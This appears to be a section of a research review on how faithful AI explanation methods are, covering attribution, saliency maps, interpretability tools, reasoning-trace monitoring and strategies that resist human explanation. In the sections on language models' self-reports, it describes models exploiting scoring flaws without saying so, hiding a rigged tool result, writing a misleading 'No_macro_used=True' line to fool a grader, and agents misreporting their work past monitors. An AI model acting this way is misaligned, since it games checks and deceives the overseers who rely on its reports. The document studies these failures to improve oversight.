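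Organisations could test explanations on their own overseers by planting errors in the machine output the overseers review, much as airport security does with X-ray screeners, and showing explanations to only half of the overseers. Both groups should see the machine's output, so that any difference in the errors they catch or the correct actions they stop comes from the explanations.

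## How faithful are the explanations that AI systems can give?

An overseer who reads every explanation carefully can still go wrong if the explanations misdescribe the system, and several popular explanation methods have failed basic tests of accuracy. The most reliable explanations make predictions that someone can check by changing the scene or the network and running the system again. Language models can also describe their own reasoning, but they often leave out what influenced them. Tools from 2026 that translate a model's internal activity into words recover some of what these descriptions omit, but they also produce many false statements.

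### Same behaviour, different reasons

The part of an autonomous system that chooses its actions is called a policy. A car's policy takes in camera images and other sensor readings, and might choose a steering angle and braking force ten times a second. These choices are harder to explain than a single classification because each action changes what the car senses next, and an action may be preparation for a later one. If a car moves left so that it can pass a parked lorry five seconds later, a list of what mattered in the current image won't reveal that plan.

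Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate two meanings of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the system, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the system. Suppose the rule "brake when anything is less than 20 metres ahead" predicts nearly all of a car's braking in traffic, but the car's network responds to the brake lights of the vehicle in front. The rule is behaviourally faithful in traffic but not explanatorily faithful. An overseer who believed it would wrongly expect the car to stop for a child, because the network is responding to brake lights.

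The main families of explanation answer different questions about the same event:

| Method | Question it tries to answer when a car brakes |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute? |
| A simpler copy | What rule would usually lead to the same action? |
| Counterfactual | What change to the scene would have kept the car going? |
| Concept test | Does the network's idea of a pedestrian affect its braking? |
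| Study of internals | What steps inside the network led to braking? |

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. SHAP, one of the most common methods, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

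where p is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, such as a sample of ordinary driving. In effect, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when j joins.

Suppose a car's braking force depends on how far away a pedestrian is and how wet the road is.

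| Inputs with their actual values | Average braking force |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Pedestrian's distance only | 40% |
| Wetness only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

Two inputs can join in two orders, so each order counts for half:

- Pedestrian's distance: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 20) = 50
- Wetness: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 30

The scores add up to 80, which is exactly the difference between the actual braking force and the baseline.

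*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is unsafe in general for an overseer to infer from attribution scores how a small change to an input would affect the output, for example that the car would brake less if the pedestrian were slightly further away. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. A linear method gives inputs that don't interact the same scores as they would get on their own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

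For example, suppose a policy's braking depends only on the distance to the car in front. It brakes at 50% when the gap is 20 metres and not at all at a baseline gap of 100 metres. Any complete method must give the distance a score of 50, because it is the only input. That score depends only on the braking at 20 and 100 metres, so it would be the same whether the policy brakes harder at 19 metres, as it should, or has a fault that makes it release the brakes.

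The problem remains when a model has many inputs. For any two ways a model might respond to a small change in an input, some models that respond in each way have identical scores. If users judge from the scores alone, their guaranteed rates of correctly recognising each kind of model add up to no more than 1, which they could achieve by guessing.

The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary over a range around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside that range. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include many functions made of straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption, but purely linear models do not, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the scores for any particular network are misleading. But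 Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

People do draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's result. They suggest instead running the model many times with slightly different inputs. A developer could place the simulated pedestrian at 18, 19, 21 and 22 metres and record how hard the car brakes each time. This is slower than reading a chart of scores, but it directly measures how braking changes with distance.

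### Heat maps of what matters

For images, attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most affect the output. Methods can find these regions by covering or blurring parts of the image, or by calculating how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two "sanity checks" for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the labels were unrelated to the images. Maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, barely changed. They seemed mostly to trace outlines in the image, which a simple filter can do without being trained on the task. Plain maps of the network's sensitivity to each pixel did change. But passing these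 checks shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned, and people may still misread it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested saliency maps on policies that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and can score well by opening a tunnel and sending the ball through it to the top of the wall. A saliency map of one policy highlighted the area around the tunnel, suggesting that the policy had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers mirrored the bricks, and in another version the ball and paddle as well. The same pattern did not appear around the moved tunnel. The policy might still have aimed at some tunnels, but the map was poor evidence that it did.

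Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game, for example by moving the bricks, to create scenes the policy could really face. Blurring part of a screen changes only the pixels and creates an image the game would never show, so the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play.

Atrey and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers rarely ran such tests. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to interpret game-playing and similar policies. Forty of the claims went beyond where the policy was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One paper, for example, claimed that a policy had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, without saying what observation could prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing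 the game.

Researchers have since made more use of this kind of test, which checks whether an explanation helps someone predict what a system will do when something changes. Newer tools often fail it too.

### Simpler copies and counterfactuals

Another approach is to fit a simpler model to the policy's behaviour. A developer might record 100,000 driving situations and the actions the policy chose, then fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. LIME, a method for explaining a single decision, fits a simple formula to the policy's outputs on slightly altered versions of the scene.

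The usual test measures how often the copy and the original agree in new situations. High agreement means less for a policy than for a classifier, because differences build up over successive decisions. Suppose the tree agrees with the policy on 99% of decisions and its errors are independent. At ten decisions a second, the chance that the two agree throughout a 50-second drive is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Once the tree chooses a different action, it may also reach situations that the policy would have avoided, for which the developer has no recordings. Even perfect agreement would show only behavioural faithfulness, since the copy might still brake for different reasons.

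A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action. Software can search for the smallest one, which means finding the scene x′ closest to the actual scene x for which the policy f chooses differently:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A counterfactual explanation might be that the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had been three metres further away. A developer can easily check this by running the car's policy on the altered scene. Even a true counterfactual can be useless, because the smallest change that alters the decision might be a scattering of pixels that no one would notice, and many different changes might have the same effect. To learn how the rest of the drive would have gone, the developer also has to simulate the next few seconds, including how other road users would react.

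Counterfactuals can also explain language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. The code named two values "max" and "min", although they were not a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, which makes the method practical for studying an incident but not for checking every action an agent takes.

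### Looking for concepts inside the network

A developer may want to know whether a car brakes because its network has recognised a pedestrian. In a method called TCAV, the developer chooses a concept, in this case pedestrians, and collects images with and without it. The developer then records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each image. Software finds the direction that best separates the two sets of activations and measures whether changing the activations slightly in that direction would make the car brake harder. As a check, the developer can repeat the process with random sets of images. If the random directions affect braking just as much, the original result is not evidence that the network brakes because it recognises pedestrians.

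A network can also represent a concept without using it. For example, it may register the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and a test that only looks for the colour will find it even if it has no effect on braking. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that methods like TCAV depend on concepts people already have, so they can miss distinctions that only the machine makes.

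Researchers can instead use software to find patterns, called features, and label them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of features chosen from a large set. A person or a language model then examines the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. The label may describe only something that tends to occur alongside what actually activates the feature. A feature labelled "pedestrian" might actually respond to zebra crossings, where pedestrians are common. Showing the network an empty crossing would expose the mistake, and switching off the feature would show whether braking depends on it.

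Intervening on a feature is still the best available test of this type of explanation. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California inside a model and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, they confirmed a prediction that could have failed. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that the researchers had traced the steps using a more readable stand-in for the model, so the explanation was first an explanation of the stand-in. The final test was partly independent of the stand-in because the original model answered "Sacramento".

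### What language models write about their own work

Most software agents built on language models can explain their actions in words. The model writes a reasoning trace while it works, and afterwards it can report what it did. The trace is more likely to be faithful than the report, because the model continues from its own earlier text and so the trace can affect what it does, while the report comes too late to affect the work it describes.

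In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

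These models are now old, and the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. Models may write more of their reasoning in the trace on harder tasks. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, models benefit from writing down intermediate results on the hardest problems because it lets them carry out many more steps in sequence. The reviewer expects this advantage to shrink as models become able to do more before writing each word, and does not think monitoring traces will work forever.

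More recently, Karvonen and colleagues applied their automated investigator to models that write traces, without planting hints. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the trace, including some for which the trace was unfaithful.

Extra training may help. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites research by Anwar and colleagues showing that it can make a model's traces more useful to a monitor. But improvements in one setting may not carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 method for making models explain themselves more faithfully, which gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set. For now, a plan to cheat that appears in a trace is a good reason to step in, but the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

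An AI system's later report of what it did can be plainly false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script.

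Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had given false accounts of their work, and that its monitors had missed some of this behaviour. An overseer therefore needs records that the agent did not write, such as the tool's log, which would have shown the 492.

### Translating internal activity into words

If a model's account leaves something out, its internal activity may still reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to turn that activity into readable text. They train two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a short description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training aims to minimise the average squared error,

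L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the recovered ones. The researchers report success as 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than that guess and a score of 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from that style.

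In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. Before it began the second line, descriptions of its activations suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote later, which a heat map of a single moment could not show.

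The descriptions also helped explain the false reports. In the rigged-tool case, they suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate analysis of the network's features supported this. In the macro case, they suggested that the model was thinking about how someone would grade its work and meant the line in the script to mislead the grader.

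In a larger test, AI agents tried to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring and to hide that it was doing so. Agents that could read the descriptions identified the underlying cause more often, and could do so even without access to the model's training data. They did not find significantly more of the model's individual bad behaviors.

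Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. A description of a text about Korean history might name a king or a book that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but an overseer would most like to rely on claims about what the model believes or intends, which are harder to check.

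Šekrst and Geld object to the training target itself. They argue that a description can contain enough information to recover the activations and still describe them wrongly. Denamganaï proves a version of this point. If every description of a car's surroundings swapped "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the second copy swapped them back before recovering the activations, the score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong about both.

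Denamganaï also tested how much readers learn from real descriptions, using two open models and about 95 conversations for each. He set 0% as the score a reader gets with descriptions from the wrong conversations and 100% as a perfect score. For one of the models, readers scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation a description came from. In another test, a language model used the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. It scored only 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves.

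An overseer who has the conversation does not need a description of it, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal if a hint caused the model's answer, which the conversation does not show. A simple statistical test on the activations could detect this, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in these models, the activations contained information that was lost when they were translated into descriptions.

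*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more success with other kinds of hidden information. The researchers asked a small model to identify people's native language from their English essays. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The researchers also reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by adding a short final stage of training in which a second model penalised such claims. But their changes did not make the descriptions better at showing whether a hint had influenced an answer. Longer training made some results worse, perhaps because the descriptions filled with details that help to recover the activations but do not help an investigator.

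Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools of this kind help predict a model's behaviour. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter what the model did. Some versions of the agent could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an "activation oracle" (a model that answers questions about activations). None of these tools improved the agent's predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

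The Jacobian lens, another tool from 2026, is cheaper and produces single words instead of descriptions. Anthropic explains that, for every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point in the future. To find these patterns, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at one layer of the network affects the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

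J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer].

Multiplying a model's current activations by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what the model is disposed to say. Both tools need a model with a vocabulary, so they would not work directly on a driving network that outputs only steering and braking.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of the lens in which researchers swapped one concept for another. They asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two.

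They also had a model choose between actions A and B after learning that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping the two strategies inside the model reversed its choice. This comes closer to explaining a policy than the spider example does, because the lens revealed the strategy behind an action rather than a recalled fact.

The patterns the lens can name never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The lens also has trouble with ideas that have no single-word name, and it does not show how the words it lists are related. A word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. Given a passage in Spanish, a model showed "Spanish" in the lens whether it was continuing the passage or naming a famous author who wrote in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish"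 for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. So an overseer who saw "pedestrian" in the lens could not assume that this was why an agent had stopped.

The lens needs much less computation than a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each point it describes, so applying it to every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Once the researchers have calculated J, the lens needs only one multiplication at each layer. The outside reviewer, whose team reproduced several of the lens results on a different model, thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting why a model did something but less useful for confirming the explanation. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

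## When does a machine's strategy resist human explanation?

People can usually understand a machine's strategy once they see it, even if they had not thought of it or had ruled it out. Explanation is much harder when the strategy has no description short enough for a person to use, or when it depends on a distinction for which people have no concept. Nobody has yet shown that an important AI system relies on a concept people could never learn, but the usual methods for examining neural networks could easily miss one.

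| Why the strategy seems strange | Example | What an explanation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had considered it | AlphaGo's move 37 | The move and what follows from it |
| People had ruled it out | Head-on gun attacks in simulated dogfights | Why the usual objection doesn't apply |
| It has no known description short enough to use | Perfect play in chess endgames | A simple rule, which may not exist |
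| It rests on a machine-only concept | Possibly some image features | A new concept |

### A move nobody had considered

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, the program played a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from childhood to play this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

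*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories, includes Silver's account. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, remembers that their commentator paused, taken aback, and that the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. An expert who could veto AlphaGo's moves might well have vetoed this one.

Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge, but *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says the general concept behind it "is yet to be understood". Both could be right. Players can see how the stone helped AlphaGo in the middle of the board, and they can try similar moves. But AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern that makes such a move good in some positions and bad in others. A player can learn the move without learning that pattern, and so may be unable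 to predict when AlphaGo would play it again.

Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, also think that making move 37 predictable would be far harder than the tasks explainable AI usually attempts. They want explanations given to experts to include projections and "what if" scenarios. Such explanations would suit move 37, whose value became clear only later in the game.

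### Tactics people had ruled out

In August 2020, DARPA held a contest of simulated dogfights between F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none. The contest's organisers (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*) attributed the program's success largely to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program would turn straight towards its opponent, fire, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

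Pilots easily understood this tactic because their training rules forbade it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), aircraft normally had to stay at least 500 feet apart. An attacker within 9,000 feet also had to stop firing when more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. These rules help prevent collisions. The Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris, a risk that would also apply in war.

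Banger says in *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article on the contest, that training rules build habits and that the program exploited his. But this explains only part of his defeat, since the simulation did not enforce the limits and both aircraft routinely broke them. The program also had perfect information about both aircraft. Its "gun" was a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide that did damage whenever it touched the opponent, and the program could aim it with superhuman precision. A pilot convinced that the tactic worked might still have been unable to carry it out.

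Here, an overseer mainly needs to know whether the reasons for ruling out the tactic still hold, and an account of the network's internals would add little. A near-collision is easier to accept when nobody is on board, and Banger told Aviation Week that in combat he would love to have an autonomous system take that kind of shot.

Machines have also used game strategies that experts had ruled out. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top players with the help of overbets, sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. According to Dharna and colleagues, many good players had ignored overbets because they associated them with bad play. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

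Sometimes people understand a strategy and still reject it. Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the war game Diplomacy, tended to build mainly ships when it played Germany, which left it open to attack from France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks he could probably improve his average results by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening because he hates throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. He objects to the amount of risk, and no further explanation would change that. A passenger might likewise object to a self-driving car that saved time on average by driving closer to other cars.

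### Perfect play that nobody can summarise

Chess programmers have worked backwards from all the possible checkmates to build tables that give the best move in every position with seven pieces or fewer. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves, and for long stretches even grandmasters can't say what the moves are for.

The tables contain no neural network and no hidden concepts, and anyone can look up an entry and check it. But people lack a description of the strategy that is both short and quick to use. One short description predicts every move: follow every possible line of play to the end, and choose the move that wins fastest. A programmer could write this out in full in a few pages, but nobody could carry it out at the board because it would take far too long.

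The same is true of some neural networks. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. If every step of its training were repeatable, the training program and its random starting numbers would be enough to recreate the network and predict all its moves. They might be a much shorter description than the network itself, but they would not help a Go player understand any of the moves.

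### How short an explanation can be

Suppose a strategy π chooses an action π(s) in each situation s, and let K(π) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes all of these choices. Now suppose an explanation E lets a reader predict every action. If a program of c bits can do what the reader does with the explanation, then that program and E together are a program for the strategy. They can't be shorter than the shortest one, so

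|E| + c ≥ K(π), and therefore |E| ≥ K(π) − c.

Any explanation shorter than this gives a wrong action, or none, in at least one situation. The term c covers everything the reader brings, including language, concepts and knowledge of the task, so an explanation for an expert can be shorter than one for a beginner.

The time a reader has to use an explanation also matters, and a driver may have only two seconds. Let Kₜ(π) be the length of the shortest program that gives each answer within time t. By the same argument, a reader who has only time t needs an explanation of at least Kₜ(π) − c bits. For a chess endgame, K(π) is small because the backwards search fits in a few pages, but Kₜ(π) may be enormous when t is a few minutes of human thought.

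No general method can find the shortest program for every strategy. Finding a short explanation proves that one exists, but people usually can't prove that none exists. Someone might still discover simple rules for chess endgames that now look chaotic.

Most possible strategies have no short description. With 1,000 situations and two actions to choose from in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strategies, but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ descriptions are shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one strategy in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a list of all 1,000 actions, which takes 1,000 bits.

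However, trained systems are not a random sample of these strategies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network can deal with new cases only if it has learned some of the regularities in its training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A network trained on random data may memorise it but never learns to generalise. If a car drives well on roads it has never seen, its strategy must therefore have a description much shorter than a list of every action in every situation. That description could still be far too long for a person to use.

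### What partial explanations can do

The limit above applies only to explanations that predict every action. To see how much an explanation can save by allowing errors, suppose that there are N situations with two possible actions in each, and that the explanation is wrong in a fraction ε of them, where ε is less than half. Adding a list of the exceptions would make it perfect. Such a list needs at most about N × H(ε) bits, where

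H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The partial explanation must therefore contain at least about K(π) − N × H(ε) − c bits. With 1,000 situations and errors in 5% of them, listing the errors takes at most about 286 bits. If we ignore c, a partial explanation of a strategy that takes 1,000 bits to describe exactly must contain at least 714 bits. For a more regular strategy that takes 300 bits, the bound is only 14 bits, so a very short explanation might be right 95% of the time.

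Andrulis and colleagues doubt that the simplified models researchers build to explain complex ones would capture superhuman strategies. One reason to share this doubt is that a simplified model can predict typical decisions well while getting the rare, surprising ones wrong. A simplified model of AlphaGo that predicted all its ordinary moves but missed move 37 would be very accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand that move.

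An explanation can also leave things out without being wrong. In chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king if the side with the rook moves first. This rule is short and has no exceptions, but it doesn't predict any of the moves.

Rules of thumb can also be enough to act on. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, while a computer defended perfectly using an endgame table. He failed the first time. He then studied the endgame and, without learning the whole table, won the rook from another position on the fiftieth move, just within the limit set by the rules of chess. Perfect play would have taken 31 moves.

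Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a system, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much more exact one. For example, a driver might find it useful to know that a car slows down for anything it can't identify. The driver couldn't predict from this how hard the car will brake, but would be prepared for what happens when a plastic bag blows across the road. A manufacturer trying to rule out a rare kind of crash would need to know the exceptions.

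### Concepts that only a machine has

In the cases so far, people had all the concepts they needed, even if they could not find a short enough rule. A machine might also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts an AI system understands and C_H for the set people understand. Concepts in C_M but not in C_H are machine-only. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the others, which nobody can effectively translate into human terms, "alien concepts".

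Pierucci and colleagues have a similar term, "xeno-representations". They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the rest:

X = M \ H.

On this definition, a distinction that people could learn but haven't yet learned seems to count as a xeno-representation, although it would not be an alien concept. Evidence of xeno-representations should therefore be easier to find than evidence of alien concepts. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas is neither a xeno-representation nor an alien concept. For example, Pierucci and colleagues observe that people understand what a mermaid is because they know about humans and fish.

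Some of the features that networks use to recognise images may resist human explanation. In a 2019 experiment that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog to people but a network classified it as a cat. They then trained a new network on many such pictures, using labels that would look wrong to a person, such as "cat" for the altered dog. The new network was much better than chance at recognising unaltered photographs. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although they looked like noise to people.

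This is good evidence that networks can use patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show that people could never understand those patterns. Some might be fine textures that a person could learn to describe with the right tools.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate a representation without knowing what it means. Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity inside a drone's network that appears whenever the drone refuses to land. Strengthening the pattern makes the drone refuse more often, and suppressing it makes the drone land. The engineers could use the pattern to trigger a warning, but without knowing what it represents, they would be less able to predict when it might appear in conditions they had not tested.

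Pierucci and colleagues consider a pattern a good candidate for a xeno-representation if it recurs reliably and affects what the model does, but attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers. They cite electronic noses as a precedent. These devices recognise smells from the combined responses of several gas sensors, and may learn useful distinctions that match no human category of smell. The xeno-representations they describe in language models are hypothetical. One would make distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to explain once found.

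### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network's internal states allow far more distinctions than people could ever describe. Let Z be the set of possible internal states. Any distinction divides Z in two, for example into the states in which the network has detected a pedestrian and all the others, so each subset of Z corresponds to a distinction. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that its subsets are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include them all. An infinite list can include every description, because descriptions are finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Most distinctions therefore have no finite description.

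The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a thermometer. If temperature can take any value within a range, there are uncountably many sets of temperatures, and most of them have no finite description. This doesn't give a thermometer concepts beyond human understanding, because it doesn't use those distinctions for anything.

A real network can't use them either. It stores finitely many numbers at finite precision, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, such as the network's own file plus the words "unit 4,012 is above 0.7". Pierucci and colleagues accept that for real networks the problem is the length of the descriptions. Even ten units that can only be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible distinctions between those states. Describing a typical distinction would take about as long as listing which side of it each of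 the 1,024 states is on.

They also accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that only research on trained models can show which ones a model uses. The argument therefore shows that many xeno-representations are possible, but gives no evidence that any exist. Having a finite description is also a poor test of whether people understand something, because anyone can read "unit 4,012 is above 0.7" without knowing what the unit responds to.

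### Reasons for optimism

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them using human instructions and ratings. Pierucci and colleagues therefore expect many of the models' concepts to match human ones. This argument is weaker for a system that learned to fly by trial and error.

Machines that learn without human examples often rediscover human ideas. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the standard corner sequences that Go players had developed over many centuries. Dharna and colleagues describe simpler experiments in which programs learned to play games where the same players meet repeatedly. Some rediscovered "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then betraying only those who betray you. Others found a way to extort opponents, a strategy theorists had identified only about a decade earlier. When a problem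 has only a few good solutions, people and machines may well arrive at the same ones.

AlphaGo Zero later dropped some of the human move sequences in favour of its own, and Hewitt and colleagues expect this to happen more widely. They accept that the gap between human and machine understanding may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with humans, but expect it to widen as machines overtake humans. Human players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences, so a gap like this need not be permanent.

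Researchers also disagree about whether different AI models come to represent the world similarly. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise the dispute, Huh and colleagues propose that models tend towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when trained on different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, though the models' representations still matched in which things were close neighbours. Two models might both place cats near dogs, for example, but arrange animals, vehicles and buildings quite differently.

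Even full agreement between models would not show that people could understand them, because the models might all share a distinction that people lack. One hypothesis is that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If so, convergence between models would be a more encouraging sign that people could understand them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems (the strong form), or most of it (the weak form). The conjecture covers systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. They give no arguments that it is true, but they think interpretability research depends on at least the weak form.

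Even if the conjecture is true, it may not be enough for oversight. The strong form assumes that people have enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices, which a driver in an emergency does not have. The weak form allows for some important behaviour that people do not understand. For example, they might understand 99% of what matters in a car's driving but not the cause of its next crash.

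People can also learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, but they argue that the description could be too long for anyone to use. They compare this to explaining what a house is every time you mention one, and propose inventing new words for machine concepts. Learning a new word takes effort, but it can shorten every later explanation that uses it. People can learn at least some machine concepts, since four leading chess grandmasters have learned several from the program AlphaZero.

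### Why searches for human concepts cannot settle the matter

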